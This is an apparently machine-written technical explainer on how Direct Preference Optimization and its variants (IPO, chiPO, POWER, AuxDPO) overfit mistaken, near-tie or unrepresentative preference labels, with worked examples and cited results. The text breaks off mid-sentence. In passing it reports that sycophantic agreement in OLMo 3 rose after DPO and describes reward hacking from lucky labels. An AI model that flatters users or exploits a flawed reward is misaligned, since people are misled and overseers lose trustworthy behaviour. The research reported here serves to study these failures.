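# Overfitting to less pertinent preference data in offline preference optimisation

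## How offline preference optimisation learns from comparisons

Offline preference optimisation fine-tunes a language model on a fixed collection of judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. A pretrained model can continue a passage of text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers usually begin by training it to imitate good example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then use comparisons to teach it which answers people prefer. The standard offline method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a longer procedure in which developers first train a separate reward model to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. Both procedures use comparisons because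 relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

### Who makes the comparisons

A comparison consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ ("winning") and a rejected response $y_l$ ("losing"). For example, the prompt might be "How long do I boil an egg for a soft yolk?", the chosen response "Six minutes, then cold water", and the rejected response a paragraph on the history of egg cookery. The comparison records only which response the annotator preferred, not whether they found the other slightly worse or useless. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as a drawback of the format, alongside the advantage of its simplicity.

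In the original method, the SFT model writes two answers to each prompt and a person picks the better one. People are slow and expensive, so developers often use a judge model instead, a second language model instructed to choose the better answer. The judge's biases then pass into the labels. Another option is a reward model, a network that scores each response. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, sampled five responses to each prompt, scored them with a public reward model, and took the highest-scoring as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. In some datasets, nobody and no model judges the individual pairs. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the training data of the open model OLMo 3 include 125,000 comparisons in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote every chosen response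 and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote every rejected one. The larger model's answer is always labelled as better, which will be right on average but wrong in some cases.

### What "offline" means

In offline training, all the comparisons exist before training starts, and the model generates no new text while it learns. Training only computes the probability the model assigns to text already in the dataset, then adjusts the model's parameters to change that probability. Online reinforcement learning requires more computation because it repeats a cycle in which the model generates new responses, a reward model or a program scores them, and the scores are used to update the model. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), DPO saves the work of generating new responses.

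Preference datasets also differ in who wrote the responses. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) calls preference data on-policy when the policy itself wrote the responses and off-policy when other models did. A fixed dataset can be either. Shao and colleagues made both kinds from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by keeping its original responses for the off-policy version and having the SFT model write new ones for the on-policy version. Strictly speaking, even the new responses are on-policy only for the first update, because the policy then changes while the responses stay fixed. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this stricter definition and classes learning from a fixed comparison set as normally off-policy. The looser definition is more convenient for comparing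 datasets because it separates responses close to the model's own writing from those written by a quite different model.

Developers in 2026 mostly use offline preference optimisation as a middle stage, followed by online reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026) describes SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the usual components of post-training, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts them in that order, ending with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. The open model families OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 both follow this sequence. *Limite 1B* (2026) reports a single pass of offline DPO, with 140 updates of 128 comparisons each, in a pipeline that also uses reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues consider the offline step easier to train and cheaper than on-policy reinforcement learning, but note that a fixed set of responses may never include the mistakes the model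 makes in its own text. The later stage does not necessarily undo what the model learned from comparisons. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that the rate of sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 more than doubled after DPO and stayed up through the reinforcement learning that followed.

### From a judgement to a loss

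To learn from comparisons, a method needs some assumption about how they arise. DPO takes over the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good it is, and that the probability of an annotator preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

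The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Under this model, even careful annotators will therefore disagree when two responses are close in quality, and will often pick the worse one.

RLHF estimates $r$ with a separate network and then looks for the policy $\pi_\theta$ that earns the most reward without moving too far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy that is usually the SFT model. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution round and wrote the reward in terms of the policy:

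$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute in practice. It depends only on the prompt, though, so it is the same for both responses in a comparison and vanishes when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the implicit reward, $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability of a response. The implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one is the margin:

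$$m = s(y_w) - s(y_l), \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $s(y)$ is the implicit reward of a response $y$, with the log of the ratio written as a difference of two logs.

DPO trains the policy to make the recorded labels as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. For one comparison the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m),$$

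and the training objective is its average over the dataset. No reward model appears in it, and no sampling.

The gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, shows what a single comparison does to the model. Training steps the opposite way:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

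The bracket sets the direction of the update, towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales the update. It is close to 1 when the policy ranks the rejected response well above the chosen one, and close to 0 when the reverse is true. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model's output degenerate.

### One comparison in numbers

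For the egg question with $\beta = 0.1$, the policy and the reference model start out identical, so both log-ratios are zero and $m = 0$. The loss is 0.693, and the comparison's gradient weight is 0.5.

Suppose that after some training the log-probability of the short answer has risen from −40 to −35, and that of the rambling answer has fallen from −42 to −57. The implicit rewards are $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ and $0.1 \times (-15) = -1.5$, so the margin is 2. The loss has fallen to 0.127 and the pull to 0.119, less than a quarter of its initial value. The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. The margin would also be 2 if the log-probability of the short answer had fallen by 2 and that of the rambling answer by 22, so the loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely.

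| Margin $m$ | Model's probability for the recorded label, $\sigma(m)$ | Loss | Pull, $\sigma(-m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

If an annotator had clicked the wrong button and the dataset listed the rambling answer as chosen, the margin for the same policy would be −2 and the pull would be 0.881, more than seven times that of the correct label. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ depends only on the margin, so a mistaken label gets the same pull as a correct one that the policy has yet to learn if their margins are equal.

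A comparison stays active much longer when $\beta$ is small. With $\beta = 0.01$, which Zhou and colleagues used in their experiments, the same change in probabilities would give a margin of only 0.2 and a pull of 0.45, barely below the starting strength.

### Five ways a comparison can be less pertinent

The expression "less pertinent data" comes from the abstract of Shao and colleagues' paper, where they claim that their method "mitigates overfitting to less pertinent data". Overfitting is learning the peculiarities of a training set that do not carry over to new cases. The abstract does not formally define which data are less pertinent, and the method itself only reduces the weight of later tokens, the words or word fragments in which a model reads and writes. As a plain description, however, the phrase suits any comparison, or part of one, that is poor evidence of the preferences the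 model is meant to serve. That can happen in at least five ways:

- The label is wrong. An annotator in a hurry marks "Sydney" as the better answer to a question about Australia's capital.
- The pair is a near-tie, or its lesson is already learned. Two summaries differ by one adjective, or a sensible reply beats a string of gibberish that the model already ranks far below it.
- The model would not write such responses. A small model trains on two polished essays by much larger models, neither of them anything like its own drafts.
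- Most of the tokens did not decide the judgement. Two worked solutions run almost word for word alike until one of them gives the wrong total.
- The judgement is out of date. In 2020 an annotator preferred the travel advice that told people to stay at home.

Each of these has its own literature. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, review work on annotation errors and on pairs where the preferred response is only marginally better, and argue that training should focus less on small differences. Zhou and colleagues call pairs far from the current policy "less informative". Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, list new information, changes in the annotator population and cultural trends among the reasons an accurate label may become inaccurate.

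The categories overlap, which makes diagnosis harder. If two responses differ in true reward by 0.4, then under the Bradley–Terry model about 40 per cent of honest labels will favour the worse one, so a set of near-ties contains many labels that look like errors even when the annotators were careful. Son and colleagues observe that preference changes over time also look like label noise if a method ignores dates. They need a different remedy, because outdated labels are concentrated in the oldest data, whereas random errors can occur anywhere in the dataset.

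Some of these defects also depend on the model. A wrong label is wrong for every model, but a comparison that the model has already learned was useful earlier in the same run, and a response that a small model would be unlikely to produce may be quite ordinary for a large one. A single fixed score for each comparison could not capture these differences. Disagreement between annotators who want different things is arguably not a defect at all. Liu and colleagues warn that ordinary DPO favours the majority in such cases. A minority annotator's comparison may be excellent evidence of what that person prefers, so discounting it as noise is a choice about whom the model should serve.

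### Where a weight can enter the loss

Most of the proposed remedies give less pertinent data a smaller weight. This weight can go in either of two places in the DPO loss, and its effect depends on which.

A pair weight $w$ stands outside the log-sigmoid and multiplies the whole loss of one comparison:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,w \log \sigma(m).$$

The gradient for each comparison is the DPO gradient times its weight $w$, so weighting changes neither the margin nor the direction of the update. Zhou and colleagues weight comparisons by the probability the policy assigns to the two responses, and Son and colleagues by how recent the judgement is. A down-weighted comparison has less influence when it conflicts with others. But unless its weight is zero, the loss still falls as its margin grows, and a model that trains for long enough can still fit the comparison if nothing opposes it.

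A token weight $a_t$ works inside the log-sigmoid. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit reward splits into one share per token, and each share can have its own multiplier:

$$\tilde m = \beta \sum_t a_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})} - \beta \sum_t a_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\tilde m).$$

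Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Shao and colleagues' method, D2PO, is of this type and uses weights that shrink over the course of the response. The weights now change the margin itself, and therefore the point at which the comparison stops influencing training.

Halving a pair's weight has a different effect from halving the weight of every token in it. In the egg comparison at $m = 2$, unweighted DPO pulls with strength 0.119. A pair weight of 0.5 cuts that to 0.060. A token weight of 0.5 on every token halves the margin to 1, which raises the sigmoid factor to 0.269. Each token's own gradient is also halved, so the pull is 0.134, slightly stronger than with no weighting. At the start of training, when the margin is zero, either kind of weight halves the pull from 0.5 to 0.25. The effects diverge as the model learns, because the token-weighted loss uses only half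 the margin and its sigmoid factor therefore shrinks more slowly. A uniform token weight below 1 is equivalent to a smaller $\beta$.

Token weights are more useful when they vary by position. Suppose 0.4 of the margin of 2 comes from the opening tokens and 1.6 from the closing ones, and the closing tokens get a weight of 0.25. The new margin is $0.4 + 0.25 \times 1.6 = 0.8$, and the sigmoid factor rises from 0.119 to 0.310. This makes the gradient on the opening tokens about two and a half times as large as before, while the gradient on the closing tokens is scaled by $0.25 \times 0.310$, or 0.078. In unweighted DPO, a model can make the gradient from a comparison nearly vanish by changing the probabilities of words that had little to do with the judgement. With these weights, the same change in the closing words adds much less to the margin, so the comparison continues to affect the opening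 ones. Whether that helps depends on whether the larger weights are on the tokens that mattered to the judgement.

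## Why DPO fits weak and mistaken comparisons

DPO scales each comparison's gradient by $\sigma(-m)$, which gives all comparisons equal weight at the start of training. Once the policy has learned what most of the data have in common, the comparisons that still have large weights are those it ranks against their labels. These include both difficult cases and mistakes.

### The pull of a wrong label

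Suppose the policy already ranks the better response in a pair ahead by a margin of $m = 3$. If the label is correct, DPO gives the pair's gradient a weight of 0.047. If an annotator flipped the label, the margin is −3 and the weight is 0.953, about twenty times as large. The ratio between the two weights is $e^{|m|}$, so it increases as the policy gets better, from 2.7 at a margin of 1 to 7.4 at 2 and 55 at 4.

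Flipped labels can therefore dominate the gradient even when they are rare. For example, ten of 100 comparisons might be flipped, with the policy ranking the better response ahead by the same margin in all 100.

| Margin in favour of the better response | Total pull of 90 correct labels | Total pull of 10 flipped labels | Flipped share of the pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 5.0 | 10% |
| 1 | 24.2 | 7.3 | 23% |
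| 2 | 10.7 | 8.8 | 45% |
| 2.20 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 50% |
| 3 | 4.3 | 9.5 | 69% |

If all 100 comparisons concern the same two responses, the policy has only one margin to adjust. The margin settles at $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$, where the gradients from the correct and flipped labels cancel and $\sigma(m)$ is 0.9, the share of correct labels. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of the preference, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is infinite when $p = 1$. The flips do limited harm in this case because the policy still ranks the right response first, only with less confidence.

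Real datasets seldom repeat a pair, however. Each comparison has its own prompt and wording, and a model with billions of parameters can use those differences to give each comparison its own margin. At the shared margin of 2.20, the average loss is 0.325. It can fall further only if the policy gives the flipped comparisons different margins from the rest. The gradient favours this, because each flipped comparison contributes nine times as much to it as a correct one does. Eventually the policy memorises all 100 labels and the loss falls close to zero. How much this matters depends on whether memorising one odd comparison also changes the answers to other prompts, which researchers can measure by deliberately flipping labels.

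Near-ties cause a similar problem even when no annotator makes a mistake. If 60 per cent of people would prefer one summary to another, the matching margin is $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41. But one annotator's click records only a winner, so the loss on that comparison keeps falling as the margin grows well past 0.41.

### A single label looks like certainty

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) bases its critique of DPO on this last point. If 80 per cent of people prefer one response to another, five annotators will all choose it about a third of the time, and the data will show a preference of 100 per cent. With one annotator per pair, the observed preference is always 0 or 100 per cent. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, no finite difference in reward produces a probability of 1, so the loss on such a pair keeps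 falling as the difference grows and never reaches a minimum.

The coefficient $\beta$ should prevent this, because it sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. That distance is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's, over responses sampled from the policy. For two responses whose rewards differ by $\Delta$, the best policy shifts the log of their probability ratio by $\Delta/\beta$ relative to the reference model. The 80 per cent preference has $\Delta = 1.39$, so the shift is 13.9 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 1.39 at $\beta = 1$. But if the data imply an infinite $\Delta$, then $\Delta/\beta$ is infinite for every $\beta$, and the best policy gives the losing response zero probability. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) restates the argument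 for the common case of a dataset with two responses per prompt.

This describes where training would end if it never stopped. The pull shrinks roughly as $e^{-m}$, so a run of two or three passes stops at a finite margin, and $\beta$ still affects how far the probabilities have moved by then. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that stopping early gives some protection. They also suggest that RLHF may suffer less because its separate reward model usually underfits labels of 0 and 1, so its scores stay finite and the penalty for leaving the reference model remains effective. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

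Their alternative is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). Under the Bradley–Terry model, DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of a response being preferred, a quantity with no upper limit. Raising the probability of winning from 0.99 to 0.999 is worth as much on this scale as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91. IPO maximises the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. For a recorded comparison this leads to a squared error with a fixed target:

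$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\frac{m}{\beta} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

The quantity $m/\beta$ is the gap between the two log-ratios. In the egg comparison, with $\beta = 0.1$, this gap had reached 20 after training. IPO's target would be 5, so its gradient would push the policy back towards the reference model, whereas DPO's would keep widening the gap.

IPO cannot detect wrong labels either. With 10 per cent of labels flipped, a margin shared across comparisons settles at 0.4 instead of 0.5, and a policy that can distinguish the comparisons can still fit every flipped one. But IPO limits the size of the error by stopping the gap for each comparison at $1/(2\beta)$.

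Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested both losses on toy problems with a handful of responses and no prompt, but not on language models. With two responses, a uniform reference model and a first response that always wins, DPO's solution gives the winner a probability of 1 at every $\beta$. IPO's gives it 0.993 at $\beta = 0.1$, 0.62 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.51 at $\beta = 10$. With three responses and one comparison of each pair, DPO converged on the overall winner at every setting they tried over 18,000 training steps, while IPO stayed near the reference model when $\beta$ was large. With four responses and $\beta = 0.1$, IPO favoured a response that beat each rival 75 per cent of the time, while DPO favoured one that lost to two of its rivals 75 per cent of the time but beat the third 99 per cent of the time, a margin that counts heavily on the log-odds scale.

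IPO's protection is also incomplete. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but not how far either moves from the reference model. Both could lose most of their probability while the loss stayed at zero. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives an example with three responses, of which the data compare only two. IPO fixes the ratio between those two, but any amount of the remaining probability can go to the third, so the KL divergence from the reference model has no upper bound. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe the same situation in an appendix and acknowledge that the loss then has infinitely many solutions.

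### Drift towards responses outside the data

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) study this drift as overoptimisation, where the model's true quality falls during training while its score under the learned reward keeps rising. They distinguish it from ordinary overfitting because the data lacks information about responses that nobody compared. A policy could rank held-out pairs from the same dataset well and still start writing kinds of answers the dataset does not contain.

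They attribute the problem to the KL divergence penalising such answers too lightly. Suppose the reference model gives a response a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the trained policy gives it 1 in 10, a thousandfold increase. That response adds $0.1 \times \ln 1000$, or 0.69, to the KL divergence. A penalty based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence averages the ratio instead of its logarithm, so the same response adds $0.1 \times 1000 = 100$. The average ratio also measures how well samples from the reference model cover the policy's responses, and hence how far to trust a reward estimated from those samples.

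χ²-preference optimisation (χPO) builds the heavier penalty into the DPO loss. It replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio $z = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with a different function:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\chi\text{PO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\text{clip}\big[\beta\,\phi(z_w) - \beta\,\phi(z_l)\big]\Big), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z.$$

Under DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, a response must become about 22,000 times as likely for its implicit reward to rise from 0 to 1. Under χPO, the same increase of 1 requires only a factor of 8.8, because $z$ grows much faster than $\log z$. But when a response is losing probability, $z$ is close to zero and $\log z$ dominates, so χPO behaves almost like DPO. The clip holds the margin between $-2R_{\max}$ and $2R_{\max}$, where $R_{\max}$ is an assumed upper bound on the true reward. Beyond either limit the comparison has no gradient, so widening the margin further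 doesn't reduce the loss.

Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data χPO needs depends on how well the data cover the target policy. Existing theory for DPO gives a requirement that depends instead on the worst-covered policy the model could represent. The χPO proof assumes that the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset, which is not true of many public preference datasets. Importance sampling addresses the mismatch between the data and the policy differently, by reweighting comparisons towards what the policy itself would write.

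### When one unlucky label is enough

In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2025) drop that assumption and examine how chance affects rarely sampled responses. They describe two types of reward hacking, which means raising a flawed measure of reward at the expense of the real one. In Type I, a poor response wins a comparison by luck and the policy learns to write it. In Type II, a good response loses by luck and the policy stops doing something it already did well.

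Their example of the lucky poor response has three possible answers. The first has a true reward of 1, the other two have a true reward of 0, and the reference model gives all three the same probability. Of the $N$ comparisons, nearly all are between the first and second answers, and on average one is between the first and third. The chance that this rare comparison occurs exactly once is at least $1/e$, and under the Bradley–Terry model the third answer has a 27 per cent chance of winning it. The probability of both is at least 0.099, so about one dataset in ten contains a single misleading label on the third answer.

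That label is enough to make DPO fail even if it is given the correct settings for the other two answers. The best available policy gives the first answer a probability of 0.58, but DPO ends at 0.42. Increasing $N$ does not help, because the rare comparison becomes proportionally rarer, and no choice of $\beta$ helps either. IPO also fails in this example, as does χPO when $\beta$ is at most one third. The rewards and the policy's parameters are bounded throughout, so the result does not depend on the infinite margins in Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' argument. In a second example with the same minimum probability, training starts from the best available policy, and all of these methods make it worse.

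To deal with lucky poor responses, Rashidinejad and Tian propose POWER. It looks for a policy that does well under the least favourable reward function still consistent with the comparisons. In its practical form the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{POWER}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{|y_l|} + \frac{1}{|y_w|} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\right]\right) - \eta\beta\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{|y_w|},$$

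where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. The last term is ordinary imitation of the chosen responses, with strength $\eta$. An answer that wins often gets many such pushes and an answer that won once gets one, so a lucky win counts for little. In the three-answer example POWER finds the best available policy once $\eta$ exceeds a small threshold, about 0.05 for 100 comparisons. It does nothing for a good response that lost by chance, and in the second example it fails too.

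Dynamic labels address that problem. Each comparison starts with a label of $l_0 = 1$, and during training the label moves towards the value at which the comparison would have no gradient. For a pair that occurs once in the data, that value is the policy's own current probability for the recorded preference, which I write here as $p_t$ without any change to the rule:

$$l_{t+1} = (1-\kappa)\,l_t + \kappa\, p_t.$$

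The gradient is proportional to $l_t - p_t$. If $p_t$ is 0.2, the update rate $\kappa$ is 0.1 and the policy does not change, ten updates lower the label $l_t$ from 1 to 0.48 and shrink the gradient by almost two thirds. When a pair is compared frequently, the policy changes faster than the label, so it still learns the preference. Rashidinejad and Tian prove both results for a simple problem with a fixed list of answers. Almost every pair in a language-model dataset occurs only once, so whether a pair counts as frequent must depend on how similar it is to other pairs, which the proof does not cover.

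The experiments compared the methods on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, with two sets of prompts. In the "base" settings other models wrote the responses, and in the "instruct" settings the initial model wrote its own. The figures are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4-Turbo, in per cent. POWER-DL is POWER with dynamic labels, and SimPO is an earlier DPO variant that, like POWER, divides by response length and has no reference model.

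| Method | HelpSteer2, base | HelpSteer2, instruct | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 8.0 | 33.4 | 4.8 | 33.4 |
| DPO | 18.5 | 40.9 | 22.5 | 44.2 |
| IPO | 20.1 | 43.0 | 10.6 | 36.6 |
| χPO | 11.1 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 44.3 |
| SimPO | 25.4 | 43.2 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| POWER | 29.6 | 43.5 | 23.7 | 46.9 |
| POWER-DL | 31.5 | 47.2 | 27.0 | 49.0 |

χPO matches or slightly beats DPO where the initial model wrote the responses and falls well behind where it did not, as its assumption would lead one to expect. IPO beats DPO on HelpSteer2, which has about 7,000 comparisons, but does much worse on UltraFeedback. POWER-DL has the highest score in every column here, but not on all of the study's other measures. χPO beat it on Arena-Hard, a second benchmark, in the HelpSteer2 instruct setting, and five other methods beat it in the UltraFeedback instruct setting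 on the win rate without the length adjustment.

The table is weaker evidence about unlucky labels. SimPO fails in the same three-answer example as DPO, yet it achieves more than half of POWER's improvement over DPO in the first column and beats POWER in the third. Length normalisation may account for much of the gain. Adding dynamic labels to POWER better isolates the effect of one component, and it raised the win rate by 2.0 to 3.6 points.

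### When the number of comparisons reverses the ranking

More labels would correct errors caused by an unlucky sample, but *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can also fail with unlimited data that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. DPO's original derivation assumes a policy that can represent any set of probabilities. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it cannot express some rewards. DPO then finds the closest reward the network can express, weighting each pair of responses in proportion to how often it appears in the data.

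In their example, three responses $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ have rewards 2, 3 and 1, so $a_2$ is the best. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where each response has probability one third. Raising $\theta$ favours $a_1$ over $a_3$, which is correct, but it also lowers the probability of $a_2$. If nearly all comparisons are between $a_1$ and $a_3$, DPO raises $\theta$ to fit them.

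With $\beta = 2$, for instance, $\theta$ goes to 0.5. The probability of the best response falls from 33 to 19 per cent, that of $a_1$ rises to 51 per cent, and the average reward drops from 2.00 to 1.88. If nearly all comparisons are between $a_1$ and $a_2$, $\theta$ moves the other way, the probability of $a_2$ rises to 42 per cent, and the average reward rises to 2.09. The ranking reverses once there are about 3.65 times as many comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_3$ as of each other pair, a threshold found by setting the gradient of the loss to zero at the starting point. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model would raise the probability of $a_2$ however many comparisons each pair had.

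Every comparison in this example is sound evidence about its two responses. The problem arises because the policy cannot fit them all and too many are of one kind. Doubling a comparison's weight has the same effect on the DPO loss as including it twice, so down-weighting a redundant group could prevent a reversal, and careless weighting could cause one.

AuxDPO, the proposed fix, adds an adjustable number $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset, so the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(m + \delta_w - \delta_l)$. A penalty confines these numbers to the part of the reward that does not affect the RLHF solution. They account for what the policy cannot express, so that fitting it no longer distorts the policy's own parameters. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The base model scored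 25.4 per cent, DPO 27.1, IPO 31.7 and AuxDPO 39.3. These scores do not establish that reversed rankings were limiting DPO's performance, since an adjustable number for each response might also absorb labelling errors. The theory describes small movements around the reference model at large $\beta$, whereas developers commonly use 0.1 or less.

Wills and colleagues add a limit that a larger model cannot remove. Suppose people choose A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time. Bradley–Terry scores that fit both rates imply that people choose A over C 94 per cent of the time. If the true rate is also 80 per cent, the ordering is still consistent, but no set of scores reproduces all three rates. More data reduce the error from chance and more parameters reduce the error from a restricted policy, but neither removes the mismatch with the Bradley–Terry formula.

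### A study that found no overfitting

One experiment counts against these arguments because it looked for overfitting in DPO and reported none. In *The Paradox of Preference*, Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr on 5,240 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two models. They used two sets of labels, one from the visitors and one from GPT-4-Turbo. They trained for two to three passes over the data and, at each quarter of training, recorded the training loss and the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions whose answers GPT-4 marks from 1 to 10.

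With GPT-4-Turbo's labels, the training loss fell from 0.212 at the first checkpoint to 0.018 at the last, while the MT-Bench score rose from 6.81 to 6.99. With human labels, the loss fell from 0.283 to 0.031, while the score peaked at 6.74 at the second checkpoint and ended at 6.72. The paper contradicts itself about the human labels. Its abstract reports no overfitting on either set, but its results section reports that DPO overfit the human labels at the default $\beta$ of 0.1, though not at the tuned value of 0.00625.

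The training losses suggest a good deal of memorisation. A loss of 0.031 corresponds to a probability of about 97 per cent for a typical recorded label. Visitors to a public website are unlikely to agree that reliably, so no general rule about good answers would predict their votes so well. The usual way to confirm memorisation is to compare reward accuracy on the training data and on held-out comparisons, but the study set none aside from this dataset.

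The design could detect only a fall in general answer quality large enough to move the MT-Bench average. When Devanathan and colleagues flipped half the GPT-4-Turbo labels, which leaves them with no information, the score was 7.08, slightly higher than with clean labels. With three quarters flipped, it was 6.98. Since the score hardly changed when most labels were wrong, it could not have revealed the harm from memorising a few bad ones. On UltraFeedback, which has some 61,000 comparisons, the score did fall, from 7.23 with clean labels to 5.93 with three quarters flipped. Devanathan and colleagues say their method may have been too insensitive, the dataset too small and the training too short.

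Their results also raise doubts about IPO. At the default $\beta$ it scored 5.48 on the human labels, well below the model's 6.75 before preference training, and after tuning it reached 7.11 against 7.18 for DPO. The bounded target evidently did not make the choice of $\beta$ less important. Zephyr's developers had earlier seen their model overfit after one pass of DPO and then perform better with further passes, so fitting the training labels closely does not always come with worse answers.

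## Correcting for randomly mislabelled comparisons

Preference datasets usually have no answer key, so researchers cannot count the wrong labels directly. Instead, they measure how often annotators agree with one another.

### How often annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets previously published only with combined labels. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39 per cent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Weighted Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.268 for MultiPref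 and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so a published dataset can show less disagreement than there was among its annotators.

Annotators can disagree about a pair without any of them mislabelling it. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which comes from lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and mistakes, from signal, which arises when annotators must draw on their own beliefs and experience and can reasonably reach different answers. Zhang and colleagues read samples of disputed pairs and sorted them by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38 per cent of the MultiPref disputes and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 ones. Formatting contributed to 20 and 32 per cent, and prompts open to more than one reading to 20 and 22 per cent.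 Factual errors and garbled output, which one annotator may notice and another miss, contributed to only 14 and 24 per cent. These shares are approximate, because the researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same pairs independently, but they support the conclusion that most disagreement reflects taste rather than error.

Even if every dispute came from a mistake, the flip rate would be far below 39 per cent, because four annotators who each err independently 12 per cent of the time will disagree on about 40 per cent of pairs. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, cite earlier studies that put preference noise higher, at 20 to 40 per cent, but they count ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones.

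### Label smoothing

The simplest way to allow for errors is to assume that every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being flipped, whatever the prompt or the responses. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, build their theory on this assumption, with $\varepsilon$ known and below one half. If people truly prefer one response with probability $p$, the share of recorded labels in its favour is

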